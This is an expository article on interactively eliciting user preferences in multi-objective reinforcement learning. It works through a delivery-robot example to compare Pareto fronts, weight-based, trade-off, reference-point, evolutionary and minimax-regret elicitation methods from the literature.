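# Interactive elicitation of user preferences during multi-objective learning

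## Choosing one policy when the user's trade-offs are unknown

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions. In multi-objective learning, where a machine has to do well by several measures at once, it has the fairly narrow job of identifying the policy, or way of behaving, that a particular user would choose when they cannot specify how much of one measure is worth how much of another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case, a water reservoir with a power plant, whose operators want electricity, water for farmers downstream and no floods on the shore, but raise the flood risk whenever they store more water for the irrigation season. They can calculate that risk with a good model of the lake, but how much weight to give it is a matter of judgement, usually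 by several people.

### Policies and value vectors

Most of this work takes place in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for which action to take in each situation, or for the probability of taking each action. The reward after each action is ordinarily a single number. A vector-valued reward is a list with one number per objective, so a reservoir controller might get +3 for power and −1 for irrigation at the same step.

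Add up those lists over a whole run, shrinking later rewards by a discount factor γ (a number below 1) for each step of delay, and average the total over the luck of many runs. The result is the policy's value vector:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here each r is one reward list and E is the average. With only one objective, V is a single number and any two policies can be ranked by it, but with two or more objectives they often can't be.

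Suppose a delivery robot can run four policies, each with a value vector of two invented scores, speed first and safety second, where higher is better. The policies are A (10, 2), B (8, 6), C (5, 8) and D (1, 9). One policy Pareto-dominates another when it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. B would dominate a fifth policy at (7, 5), so nobody who cares about speed and safety would want that policy. None of the original four dominates another, because every gain in speed comes with a loss in safety. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that no other policy's vector dominates, which here are those of A, B, C and D.

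The test rules out bad policies but cannot choose among the rest. All four of the robot's policies are on the front, and the robot can run only one at a time. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that knowing the value vectors of several policies is not enough to decide which one to prefer.

### Utility functions and weights

The missing information is the user's utility function, u, which converts a value vector into one number for how much the user likes it. The user need not be able to state this function. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) allow that it may be implicit in the user's thinking, but hold that a person still uses something like it whenever they choose one policy.

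The weakest common assumption about u is monotonicity, which means that utility rises when a policy improves on one objective and gets no worse on the others. This is enough to justify considering only policies on the Pareto front. For any policy off the front, some other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so every monotonic u ranks the other policy higher.

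Linearity is a much stronger assumption. A linear utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, in which the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. For the robot, a weight of w on speed leaves 1 − w for safety. Policy A then has utility 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, and the same calculation gives the utilities of the other policies.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Utility at weight w | Best when w is |
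|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 9 | 9 − 8w | up to 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 8 − 3w | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2w | 0.4 to 2/3 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w | above 2/3 |

Each policy's utility is a straight line in w, and the best policy at any weight is the one whose line is highest. D and C cross where 9 − 8w = 8 − 3w, at w = 0.2. C and B cross at 0.4, and B and A at 2/3. Because the slopes rise from −8 through −3 and 2 to 8, a line that has been overtaken is never highest again as w increases. At each crossing point, the user is indifferent between the two policies.

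The system can now find the user's policy without learning the exact value of w. It first asks "B or C?" A user who says B has w above 0.4 and must prefer A or B, so the system then asks "A or B?" A user who says C has w below 0.4, and the second question is "C or D?" A user who answers B to both questions has revealed only that w lies between 0.4 and 2/3, but that is enough to choose B. Two questions are enough for every user whose utility is linear and who answers accordingly. No scheme of two-way questions can guarantee fewer, because one question has only two answers and there are four policies to tell apart. Starting with "A or D?" may take three questions, because it splits the weights at 0.4375 and a user who answers D might still want B, C or D.

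Utility loss is the true utility of the best available policy minus that of the chosen policy. For a user with w = 0.5, the utilities are 6 for A, 7 for B, 6.5 for C and 5 for D, so choosing A gives a utility loss of 1 and choosing D gives a loss of 2. Cumulative regret is the sum of the utility losses from every action the system takes while it is still learning. If each delivery counts as one action, a robot that tries A for ten deliveries and then settles on B has a cumulative regret of 10 and a final utility loss of zero. Whether this regret matters depends on whether the ten deliveries took place in a simulator or in front of the user's house.

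### When no weights fit

Some reasonable users have preferences that no weight w can represent. Roijers and colleagues imagine the owner of mining equipment who can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less of each. The owner may prefer the mixed site, perhaps because it keeps two sets of clients partly happy, even though no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. Similarly, suppose the robot also has a policy at (6.5, 6.9). No other policy dominates it, but its utility, 6.9 − 0.4w, is higher than C's only when w is above about 0.42 and higher than B's only when w is below 0.375, so it is not the best for any w. A user who cares mostly about the worse of the two scores would still pick it, because its worse score is 6.5 and B's is 6, but a system that assumes linear utility will never offer it.

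When the utility function u is nonlinear, it also matters whether the user experiences the average of many runs or only a single run. Suppose a robot scores (10, 0) on half its days and (0, 10) on the rest, and the user cares only about the worse score. The user would rate the average, (5, 5), at 5, but would rate each individual day at 0. Mertens and colleagues use a server that edits large numbers of videos a day as an example where the utility of the average is appropriate, and a patient who undergoes a treatment once as an example where the average utility is appropriate. The two measures are equal when u is linear.

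### Why not just ask for the weights?

People find it much easier to choose from a set of actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. Decision analysts therefore show the alternatives first and ask about preferences afterwards, rather than asking the user to state w before learning starts. Some researchers would say that a well-designed problem has a single reward to begin with. Roijers and colleagues take the clearest form of this view to be Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward captures all that we mean by goals. They accept that if a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, a planner could in principle price the lost beauty by the fall in nearby house prices, but reply that stating weights in this way still means weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

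In the robot example, a user who makes a large change, from w = 0.45 to w = 0.65, still gets policy B, but one who moves only from 0.39 to 0.41 gives up two points of safety for three of speed. Nobody could know this without seeing the four value vectors, which are not available before learning. Hayes and colleagues describe the same problem with power stations, where doubling the reward for output need not double the output. The right weight also depends on the units. If the designer rescored speed out of 100, a user with w = 0.5 would have to report 1/11, about 0.09, to get the same policy, though they care about speed as much as before.

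In practice, engineers often guess the weights, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust. Hayes and colleagues object that this process tries only a few of the possible weightings, so the result may be acceptable but far from the best. They also object that it leaves the engineer making a choice that belongs to a government or a patient. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second examined the policies produced by several utility functions and found some that were better.

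Even experts are bad at writing down reward numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set rewards for a small grid world in which the agent should stay fed for as long as possible and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. For 53%, the best policy under their numbers differed significantly from what they intended. They had typically rated how good each situation was in itself, whereas the learning algorithm adds rewards up over time. The task had a single goal, so this is only an analogue for weighing objectives against each other, but I would not expect a lay user with two competing goals to do better.

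Research on weights themselves gives more direct evidence. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, studied people's tendency to give every attribute the same weight. For the robot, that would mean w = 0.5 and policy B, whatever the user cared about. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested a more careful method on 336 people, who imagined choosing a flat by its rent, its commute and its distance from the shops. Instead of stating weights, participants answered questions such as how far the rent would have to fall from 1,500 euros a month to be worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. The researchers computed weights from the answers twice, once with each person's most important attribute as the yardstick and once with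 the least important. A consistent person would get the same weights both ways. The attribute of middling importance had a mean weight of 0.272 when the most important attribute was the yardstick and 0.331 when the least important one was. The largest gap for any one participant was about 0.66.

An average shift of 0.06 would do the robot's user little harm. Someone whose true w is 0.37 might report 0.43, get B instead of C, and lose 0.15 in utility. A shift of 0.65 would do much more harm. A cautious user whose true w is 0.15 would report 0.80 and get A, worth 3.2 to them, instead of D, worth 7.8. Sun and colleagues found that combining both yardsticks reduced the bias, so careful questioning can correct some of the error, though it takes more questions. They also excluded 68 people whose answers fell outside the permitted ranges or never varied, which they attributed to inattention or misunderstanding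 the questions.

The questions in that experiment were also comparisons, between imaginary flats, so asking for comparisons does not solve the problem by itself. Still, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue from earlier research, in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, that people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score each one, and that their comparisons are more stable over time, while scores can change with mood. The robot's user has a further advantage over the flat hunters, because the user's answers only have to identify the right interval of w, and the intervals are wide.

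With four policies, the system could show the user the whole list, and Hayes and colleagues recommend this when the set is small enough. Often it is too large, since a Pareto front can contain infinitely many policies. There can also be many objectives to compare, and they cite work on buying a single tank that lists about seventeen. Users can't pick a policy just by reading a table that large, so the system has to choose what to ask them.

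### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about how to represent the system's uncertainty about the user's preferences. Suppose the user has just picked B over C. If the system treats that answer as certain, it rules out every w below 0.4 and can look for the policy with the smallest worst-case utility loss over the remaining weights, a criterion called minimax regret. But users make mistakes. A user with w = 0.8 who says C by mistake will end up with C, since the follow-up question offers only C or D, and will lose 2.8 in utility. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore treat each answer as a comparison of true utilities with random noise added. Choosing B over C then makes low values of w less likely without ruling them out, and the system keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have.

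The other dispute is about when to ask. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining what multi-objective agents do, divides methods into those that learn one policy and those that learn a set from which one can be selected using the user's preferences. If the agent learns the set first, every question can be about something it can actually do, but it may spend most of its effort on policies this user would never pick. Hayes and colleagues also describe an agent that questions the user while it is still learning. It can aim for a single policy from early on, but its early questions have to be about policies it has only partly learned.

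## Interactive methods from multiple-criteria decision making and their use in reinforcement learning

In the early 1970s, operations researchers in multiple-criteria decision making began writing programs that collect a user's preferences during a search. The user, called the decision maker, looks at an outcome and answers a question about it, and the program uses the answer to search for a better outcome. The field mostly deals with planning problems, such as production schedules and water supply, where a formula gives the outcome of any plan, so the program doesn't need to learn it.

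The best argument for interactive methods is that people often find out what they want by seeing what they can have. Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004), in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*, describe a water-management study that included a limit on water quality. When the analysts relaxed the limit slightly and searched again, they found acceptable plans that cost significantly less. A questionnaire at the start would have recorded the limit as a firm requirement. The delivery robot's user could make the same mistake by asking in advance for a safety score of at least 7, which leaves only C (5, 8) and D (1, 9). On seeing B (8, 6), the user may decide that three more points of speed than C are worth going one point below the limit. If they keep the limit instead, they will know how much speed they are giving up.

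A user could also learn all this from a complete set of finished policies, so the case for steering the search also depends on how much computation it saves. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* that computing a whole Pareto front takes a lot of computation. However, the user's early answers may be anchored on the first outcomes they see, and steering by those answers could keep the search from ever reaching some policies.

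### Asking for trade-off rates

*An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* (Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, 1972) illustrates its method with the running of an academic department. The program repeatedly asks the user which direction of change would increase their utility, then moves in that direction. The steps below follow Miettinen's account in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (1994), but use the robot as the example. Here the robot may pick a policy at random each morning. By varying the probabilities, it can achieve any average on the line between two policies. For example, if it runs A on half of its days and D on the other half, its average is (5.5, 5.5).

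Suppose the user ranks outcomes by speed times safety, though they could never say so, and the search starts at A (10, 2). The program needs the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of safety that one point of speed is worth to the user at the current outcome:

m = (∂u/∂speed) / (∂u/∂safety)

The program asks the user how much extra safety would make up for losing one point of speed. The product of speed and safety at A is 20, so at a speed of 9 the user needs a safety of 2.22, which is 0.22 more than at A. The program then looks for the policy that maximises 0.22 × speed + safety. This linear utility has a normalised weight of 0.18 on speed, and its best policy is D. Because the rate of 0.22 is only right near A, the program shows the user five points on the line from A to D and asks for their favourite. They choose the halfway mixture, (5.5, 5.5).

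There, one point of speed is worth about 1.22 points of safety, which corresponds to a weight of 0.55, and the search moves towards B. Every step towards B improves both scores, so the user chooses to go all the way to B. At B the user's answer is 0.86, which corresponds to a weight of 0.46. The best policy for that weight is B itself, so the search stops. B does have the highest product of any policy or mixture, 48.

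This procedure uses an optimisation algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. It converges if the utility function is smooth and concave (each further point on an objective adds no more than the one before), the attainable outcomes form a convex set, and the answers are accurate enough. The inventors claimed that the error at least halves in each of the early rounds, but they could not say how many rounds this applies to. Dyer later found that, under certain assumptions, inconsistent answers slow the method down but don't stop it from converging.

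Miettinen is still unconvinced by the method in practice. The user can be shown bad options along the way, such as the halfway mixture above, which is worse than B on both scores. A user who lost patience and stopped there would end up with a dominated policy. The rates are also hard to state. People cannot perceive very small changes, so the program has to ask about larger ones, which makes the answers approximate. If it had asked the user at A about three points of speed instead of one, the implied weight would have been 0.22 and the search would have started towards C. That does no harm here, but Miettinen cites an example in which such errors end the search at the wrong solution. She also repeats a question that Hemming imagined asking a politician, about how much extra unemployment would exactly offset a one-point fall in inflation. In *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches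 to Multicriterion Optimization*, Wallenius tested the method on business students and managers, using a production-planning problem for a fictitious company. By Miettinen's account, they also had trouble with these rates.

### Cutting down the weights

Users may know whether they like a trade-off even if they cannot put a number on it. *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem* (Zionts and Wallenius, 1976) therefore presents a method in which users answer only yes-or-no questions, and proves that it converges. The basic version assumes that utility is linear and uses the answers to narrow down the weights.

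The program picks some weights, finds the best policy for them and compares it with its neighbours, meaning the policies that become best when the weights change just enough. For the robot, a starting weight of 0.5 on speed gives B, whose neighbours are A and C. If the user prefers the current value vector V to a neighbour's vector V′, every acceptable set of weights must satisfy

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … > w₁V′₁ + w₂V′₂ + …

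If the user prefers B to both neighbours, their w is between 0.4 and 2/3, as before, and the search ends. If they prefer C, the program picks a new weight below 0.4 and repeats the process.

When two outcomes are too similar to compare, the program presents the user with a tradeoff instead, such as gaining three points of speed for every two points of safety lost. Kaliszewski and Zionts show that the user's answer rules out the same weights as a comparison would. If the user accepts the tradeoff in this example, the result is again 3w − 2(1 − w) > 0, or w > 0.4.

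When a user's utility is nonlinear, sensible answers can imply contradictory weights. For example, a user whose utility is the smaller of safety and 1.5 times speed prefers C to B, which requires w below 0.4, and A to D, which requires w above 0.4375. The program would not ask about both pairs here, because A and D aren't neighbours. However, *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, which extends the method, attributes such conflicts to approximating a curved utility with straight lines. In Zionts and Wallenius's later version, the program deletes the oldest constraints until some weights are possible again. This also lets users undo early mistakes, although it discards good answers along with bad ones.

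The method also finds only corners of the attainable set, so it cannot recommend a mixture of B and C, even to a user who would like the mixture best. In a comparison that Buchanan and Daellenbach published in 1987, users found this method easy to understand and use, but rated it the worst of four because they did not feel in control. The method that did best showed them six outcomes at a time and let them pick a favourite. This was one experiment with three objectives, but it suggests that easy questions are not enough to make users feel in control.

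### Stating aspiration levels

In a reference-point method, the user names the scores they would like, and the program finds the closest available solution or a better one. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki doubts that anyone thinks in terms of trade-offs. When he goes shopping, he knows he needs milk, bread and a shirt for his son, and he might buy a toy if there is money left. He also suspects that a senior official faced with a long series of comparisons would send the analyst away.

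The obvious way to use an aspiration is to choose the policy whose value vector is nearest to it. This goes wrong when the user asks for too little. If someone asks for (4, 7) and the robot has a policy with exactly those scores, its distance is zero and no policy can be nearer, although C is a point better on both objectives. Wierzbicki's alternative is an achievement scalarizing function, which rewards outcomes for exceeding the aspiration. In a form for scores where higher is better, with r for the aspiration, it is

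s(V) = minᵢ μᵢ(Vᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ μᵢ(Vᵢ − rᵢ)

Each Vᵢ − rᵢ is how far a policy exceeds the aspiration on one objective, and is negative if the policy falls short. The positive numbers μᵢ put the objectives on comparable scales. The first term is the policy's worst result relative to the aspiration, and the program chooses the policy with the highest s.

Suppose the robot's user asks for (7, 7), which no policy can achieve, and that both μs are set to 1 and ρ to 0.01. The table includes policy E, at (6.5, 6.9), which no choice of weights selects.

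| Policy | Speed minus 7 | Safety minus 7 | Worse of the two | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 3 | −5 | −5 | −5.02 |
| B (8, 6) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| C (5, 8) | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2.01 |
| D (1, 9) | −6 | 2 | −6 | −6.04 |
| E (6.5, 6.9) | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.51 |

The program offers E. The main mathematical advantage over weights is that a user can reach policies in the non-convex parts of the front by moving the aspiration. The small second term breaks ties. Without it, a policy at (7.5, 6) would score −1, the same as B, although B is faster and just as safe. In *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, Wierzbicki (1998) warns readers to use the version without this term with extreme care, if at all.

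The program then shows the user the best result it can achieve for the requested (7, 7), which is (6.5, 6.9). The user can accept this result or change their aspiration levels. The program also shows a few alternatives, each found by raising one aspiration level by the distance between the requested and achieved points. That distance is about 0.51 here, and raising the aspiration level for speed to 7.51 produces B.

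The scales μ seem to act as weights. If the designer rescored speed out of 100 and left both μs at 1, the same request would produce B instead of E. Wierzbicki replies that any measurement involves choosing a reasonable range, and that the function only approximates the user's preferences locally, and the user corrects it with their next request. This reply works if the user makes another request, but a user who states one aspiration and leaves gets a policy that depends partly on the designer's choice of units.

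Wierzbicki goes further and argues that the program shouldn't try to model the user's utility. It should behave like perfect staff who take the boss's targets, improve on them where possible and say so where they can't. The user can then change their mind at any point, but Miettinen points out that they get no help in finding better solutions, and an indecisive user may take a long time to finish. In other methods, the user specifies how objectives should change instead of setting targets. In STEM (1971), the user names the objectives they are willing to relax and by how much. In NIMBUS, which Miettinen applied to the continuous casting of steel, the user sorts the objectives by whether each should improve, stay the same or be allowed to get worse.

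### Steering a population

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, creates new ones by combining and randomly altering old ones, and decides which survive. A common version, NSGA-II, first keeps candidates that few others dominate and then favours those that are spread out. As the number of objectives grows, almost every candidate becomes undominated, so dominance is little help in deciding which should survive. The user's answers can then be used to rank them. Deb, Sinha, Korhonen and Wallenius (2010) had the user rank a varied handful of candidates, fitted a polynomial utility function to the ranking, and used it to guide NSGA-II, repeating this as the search went on.

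Quadt and colleagues replace the polynomial with a decision tree that the user can read. Each branch splits the candidates by a threshold on one objective, and each leaf gets an estimated utility. To choose a threshold, the program takes the compared pairs that the threshold would separate and checks whether the winners are mostly on the same side. Suppose three candidates lie in a row, and the user prefers the middle one to both others and the left one to the right one. A threshold between left and middle separates two pairs whose winners fall on opposite sides, so it scores zero. A threshold between middle and right also separates two pairs, but both winners are on the left, so it scores 2/3 and becomes the first split. The program then drops the comparisons it has explained and splits again between left and middle, which isolates the middle region as the best. The evolutionary search ranks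 candidates by dominance, then by leaf estimate, then by spread. The estimates also help choose the next question, which pairs candidates either from different leaves or from within the best leaf.

They tested this on standard benchmark problems with two to five objectives and 50 simulated users per problem. Each run began with an unguided search, followed by four rounds of questions with 100 generations of search after each. Each round had as many questions as objectives, so a run with five objectives used 20 questions. They compared the method with DT-EMOA, an older tree method, and PBO-R-NSGA-III, which uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is harder to interpret. The figures below are medians relative to the same evolutionary algorithm without questions.

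| Method | Average candidate, 4 objectives | Best candidate, 4 objectives | Average candidate, 5 objectives | Best candidate, 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tree method | 41% better | 7% worse | 34% better | 22% worse |
| PBO-R-NSGA-III | 48% better | 76% worse | 53% better | 109% worse |
| DT-EMOA | 43% better | 131% worse | 43% better | 184% worse |

With every method, steering improved the average candidate but made the best one worse. Quadt and colleagues explain that a guided search concentrates on the region the user is estimated to like, so even a small error in that estimate can exclude the user's favourite. The best candidate worsened least with the new method, which narrowed the search more cautiously. Both measures are a little artificial, since the best candidate matters only if the user can find it. Steering would help a user who picks at random but hurt one with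 the patience to find the best candidate. With five objectives, the final population has 128 members, so finding the best by a plain knockout would take 127 comparisons.

In their case study on car design, the tree was also easy to misread. After 12 answers from a simulated user who wanted low weight, gentle deceleration and little damage to the cabin, it put the best cars at or above 1,676 kilograms. This was because accepting more weight in that part of the tree allowed better results on the other two objectives, not because the user wanted a heavy car.

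### When the candidates are policies

The benchmark searches with two objectives ran for about 1,400 generations with a population of 32, or roughly 45,000 candidates, and evaluating each candidate only required computing a formula. If each candidate were a policy that took an hour to train, the same search would take about five years on one machine. Methods that need few optimisations per question are therefore better suited to reinforcement learning. Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg's method needs one optimisation per round, while a reference-point method needs one plus an additional one for each objective. Zionts and Wallenius's method relies on linear programming to find the neighbours of a solution, and an agent without a model of its environment would have to train policies to find them.

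The type of optimisation also affects which algorithms can be used. To find the best policy at given trade-off rates, the program can multiply each reward by its rate, add the results and use any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise the total. This doesn't work for an achievement function, because its value for the total rewards isn't generally the sum of its values at each step. For example, if the function takes the smaller of two scores and the robot earns (10, 0) on one step and (0, 10) on the next, the smaller score is 0 at each step, but the smaller total is 10. Hayes and colleagues give this loss of additivity as a reason why many reinforcement-learning frameworks cannot turn a nonlinear utility into a single reward.

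Value vectors are also estimates. If the robot's speed score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.5, and reducing that to 0.1 takes 2,500 runs. Suppose the program overestimates C as (5.5, 8) and asks a user with w = 0.42 to choose between B and C. The user picks C, which is correct for the values shown and implies w < 0.444. If the program later corrects C to (5, 8) and recalculates the constraint from the recorded preference for C over B, it gets w < 0.4, which excludes the user's true weight. The program therefore has to store the values it showed along with the user's choice.

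Random mixing fills in the gaps between policies, which gives Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg's method the convex set it needs. The points on the lines between policies require no extra training. Mixing can also make E unnecessary, because tossing a coin between B and C gives an average of (6.5, 7), which dominates E's (6.5, 6.9). But this only helps a user who cares about averages. A user who judges each day by its worse score would be better off with E, if E scores the same every day.

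Some reinforcement-learning methods use reference points. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé had an agent choose actions by their weighted distance from an ideal point, which the agent set from the best values it had seen, without input from the user. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) came closer to Wierzbicki's idea. It trained one neural network that takes the desired return on each objective as an input, so a user could in principle change their request without retraining. Unlike an achievement function, though, the network doesn't guarantee a sensible compromise when the request is impossible, and impossible requests are normal in a reference-point dialogue. Both papers used the mathematics of reference points, but neither tested its algorithm with a person who looks at the result and revises the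 target, so they don't show whether users benefit.

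## Asking until the worst-case regret is small

A program can recommend a policy, and put a limit on how bad the recommendation could be, without assigning probabilities to the user's possible utilities. It keeps every utility function that fits the answers so far, calculates the most the user could lose under any of them, and stops asking when that loss is acceptable. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) developed this approach in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* for choosing among very large numbers of products, such as rental cars. They argue that limits on a user's utility are easier to obtain than a sensible probability distribution over utilities. They also think good average results are little comfort to a user whose own recommendation turns out badly.

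### Calculating the worst-case loss

Let W be the set of weights that fit the answers so far. The pairwise max regret of choosing the policy with value vector V instead of V′ is the most that the user could lose by it:

PMR(V, V′) = max over w in W of w·(V′ − V)

Here w·V is the linear utility of V at weights w. The max regret of V is its largest pairwise max regret against any candidate, and the minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any candidate achieves:

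MR(V) = max over V′ of PMR(V, V′)

MMR = min over V of MR(V)

For linear utilities, each pairwise max regret is the solution of a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the weights:

maximise w·(V′ − V)
subject to w·(P − R) ≥ 0 for each answer in which the user preferred P to R,
every wᵢ ≥ 0, and w₁ + w₂ + … = 1

Standard software solves such programs quickly. Comparing the delivery robot's four policies takes 12 of them, one for each ordered pair, and comparing 100 policies would take 9,900. With two objectives, W is an interval of w and the solution is always at one end, so the robot's regrets can be worked out by hand. Before the user answers any questions, w can be anything from 0 to 1.

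| Recommended policy | Loss against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| B (8, 6) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C (5, 8) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| D (1, 9) | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The program recommends B, with a worst-case loss of 3. That loss occurs if the user has w = 0, which means they care only about safety and would have preferred D.

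Suppose the user now says they prefer B to C, so w is at least 0.4. Although the user has just chosen B, the program switches its recommendation to A, because A can now lose at most 1.6, at w = 0.4, while B can still lose 2 to A at w = 1. If the program then asks "A or B?", either answer brings the worst-case loss to 0.

Minimax regret can also change its recommendation when a candidate it didn't recommend is removed. If w is at least 0.35, B has a max regret of 2 and A has one of 2.15, because C could be better than A by that much. Without C, A's max regret falls to 1.9, so the program recommends A instead of B, although nothing about A, B or the user has changed. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on irrelevant alternatives is a known difficulty with the criterion. It is awkward for a learning system because the candidate set keeps changing. They also accept that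 many people find minimax regret too cautious, but reply that a few questions usually reduce the worst-case loss so much that the caution hardly matters.

### Choosing the next question

In the current-solution strategy, the program asks the user to compare two policies it has just calculated, the recommended policy and the rival that could make them regret it most. If the user prefers the recommended policy, choosing it over that rival can no longer cause regret. If they prefer the rival, the worst-case regret may not fall immediately, but the answer usually rules out many weights.

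For the robot, the first question is therefore "B or D?". A user who says B has w above 0.3. The program still recommends B, which could now be worse than A by as much as 2, so it asks "A or B?". If the user says B again, B could be worse than C, but by at most 0.5. A user who can accept that difference can stop after two questions, and anyone else needs a third. Starting with "B or C?" never takes more than two, so the strategy doesn't always ask the fewest questions, but it needs no extra computation to choose a question.

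Boutilier and colleagues suggested these comparisons but tested questions about whether one number in the user's utility function is above a given value. Their car-rental problem had about 62 billion possible cars, so the program couldn't check every pair. Instead, it used constraint generation, which finds the best choice against a short list of rivals, adds that choice's worst rival to the list and repeats. With only A on the list, the robot's program would choose A, whose worst rival is D. With A and D on the list, it would choose B. B's loss of 3 against D is its largest loss against any policy, so the calculation can stop without adding B or C to the list. For the car-rental problem, a list of 63 rivals was enough.

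In tests with simulated users who always answered correctly, the current-solution strategy reduced the worst-case loss from 18% of the best utility to under 2% in 80 questions. Choosing each question took 83 seconds, but limiting the calculation to five seconds barely changed the results. A simpler strategy that always asked about the most uncertain number did much worse, because many of its questions concerned cars that nobody could rent.

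### Unknown rewards in sequential tasks

The same method works when the designer of a sequential task doesn't know the rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2009, treated the reward for each action in each state as an unknown number between two limits. They described a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its value is then

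r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + …

where each f is one of these frequencies and r is the reward that goes with it. This is the familiar weighted sum, with the frequencies as the value vector and the unknown rewards as the weights. However, finding the worst rival now means choosing a policy and a set of rewards together, which is only practical to do exactly for small tasks. Regan and Boutilier used an approximation for larger ones, with an average error well under 10%.

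Their program asks questions such as "Is this reward at least 5?" To choose one, it multiplies the remaining range of each reward by how often the recommended policy or its worst rival earns it, and asks about the midpoint of the reward with the largest product. On 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, this found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Most of the rewards were still very uncertain, and their ranges added up to 68% of their original total. The program had already found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, so about half of the questions only helped prove that the policy was good. A user who doesn't need the proof would rather skip them, but the program cannot measure how small the true loss is.

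Regan and Boutilier also tested maximin, a rule that chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value. If the robot's user has a w of at least 0.4, B guarantees a utility of 6.8 and A only 5.2, so maximin chooses B, while minimax regret chooses A. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative because it can reject a policy based on rewards under which every other policy would also do badly. In a task of allocating computing resources to two servers, their minimax regret method asked about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards, while the same question strategy with maximin asked about 68%. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), they extended the approach to rewards that are sums of separate parts.

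Users may find it hard to say whether a reward is above a certain number. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) therefore assumes only that the user can rank the rewards and compare collections of them. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, repeatedly updates the value of each state by choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The interactive version counts how many rewards of each rank an action is expected to produce, and compares these counts instead of numerical values.

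Suppose the robot's deliveries can be bad, fair or good. The program can set bad to 0 and good to 1, which leaves only the value of fair, x, unknown. If one action leads to one bad and one good delivery and another leads to two fair ones, the comparison depends on whether 2x is more than 1, so the program asks the user which they prefer. If the user prefers the two fair deliveries, x is at least 0.5. The program can then deduce that three fair deliveries are better than one good and two bad, because 3x is at least 1.5. It uses a linear program to make such deductions and asks the user only when the earlier answers don't settle the comparison. Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the task.

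In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) cut many unnecessary questions from the original algorithm. If a third action is better than the first two, there is no need to ask which of those two is better, so their version collects all the actions before asking anything. It also starts with the questions likely to rule out the most reward functions, and tolerates small errors in early rounds, when the values are still rough. On a server task with 90 states and 10 actions, these changes reduced the average number of questions from 189 to 109, then to 87 and then to 66.

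| Work | Task | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutilier and colleagues | 62 billion rental cars | 160 | Worst-case loss almost zero |
| Boutilier and colleagues | 48 million houses | 120 | Worst-case loss under 5% of best utility |
| Regan and Boutilier | Servers, 90 states, 10 actions | 200 | Worst-case loss almost zero |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Servers, 90 states, 10 actions | 66 | Algorithm converged |
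| Gilbert and colleagues | Helping a person with dementia wash their hands | 71 | Algorithm converged |

The two server results can't be compared fairly, because Gilbert and colleagues gave their program the order of the rewards in advance and asked a different type of question. Even 66 comparisons is a lot for someone choosing how a robot should deliver parcels, though it might be reasonable for an expensive computing system.

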